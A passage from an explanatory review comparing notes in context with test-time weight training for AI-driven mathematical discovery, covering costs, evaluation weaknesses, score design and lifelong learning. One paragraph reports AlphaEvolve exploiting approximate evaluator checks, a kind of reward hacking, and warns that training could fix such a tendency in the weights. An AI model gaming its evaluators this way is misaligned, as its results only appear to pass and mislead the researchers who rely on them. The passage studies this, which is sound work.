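Notes also beat weight updates in the other six comparisons, which used smaller models and included two more problems. With an 8-billion-weight model, using notes took 83–85% less computing than training, counting the computing used to write and choose the notes. Adding training to the notes made the results worse on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it, but Mirtaheri and colleagues got their best average result by combining context with RL.

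This is strong evidence that notes can replace weight updates on problems of this kind, but the margins are small and the comparison has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues took the scores for weight updates from the original papers rather than rerunning the methods, and their own ThetaEvolve runs used a single random seed, although luck can matter a lot in such searches. On the Erdős problem, their fixed-weight search without notes did worse than independent attempts in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study, even though the search could build on earlier solutions. The comparison also leaves out the kernel contest, where weight updates had shown their clearest benefit. All five problems ask for a mathematical object with a good score, and the useful strategies may be easy to write down as notes.

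Training only a small model that advises a larger one can also reduce the cost. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model learns to write guidance during the search, while a frozen 120-billion-weight model writes the solutions. On a task called Polyomino, this scored 83.19 and cost about $120, while training the large model with TTT-Discover scored 83.72 and cost $283. Training the small model to give advice also worked better than training it to write whole solutions. *CURIO* (2026) likewise treats search and weight updates as complementary.

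### The need for a score

All these methods depend on a score that a computer can calculate, and designing the score can be a large part of the work. In one of AlphaEvolve's problems, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that each touched all the others. Counting the pairs that touch would have given little guidance, because two cylinders that almost touch would score no better than two far apart. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. The person who chose that score had already worked out what progress would look like, which is often the hardest part of open-ended research.

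Systems can also exploit flaws in how they are scored. AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes when an evaluator checked a condition only approximately, such as by testing whether a function was positive only at selected points. With test-time training, a tendency to look for loopholes could end up in the weights, where it is harder to remove than a stored program.

Mirtaheri and colleagues note that most test-time training methods also reset the weights afterwards. AlphaProof starts again from its general network when it trains on new problems. TTT-Discover trains the model to solve the current problem, even if the model becomes worse at everything else. The proof or program is kept, but the adapted weights are usually no longer needed once the problem is solved.

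This is very different from the lifelong learning that Sutton wants, in which each skill becomes a foundation for the next. To test for lifelong learning, researchers could keep the adapter from one problem, continue training it on a series of related ones, and compare it with a fixed-weight model that carries forward its programs and notes. If the adapter helped more with each new problem while the notes stopped helping, that would support learning in the weights in a way that a single record-breaking solution can't.
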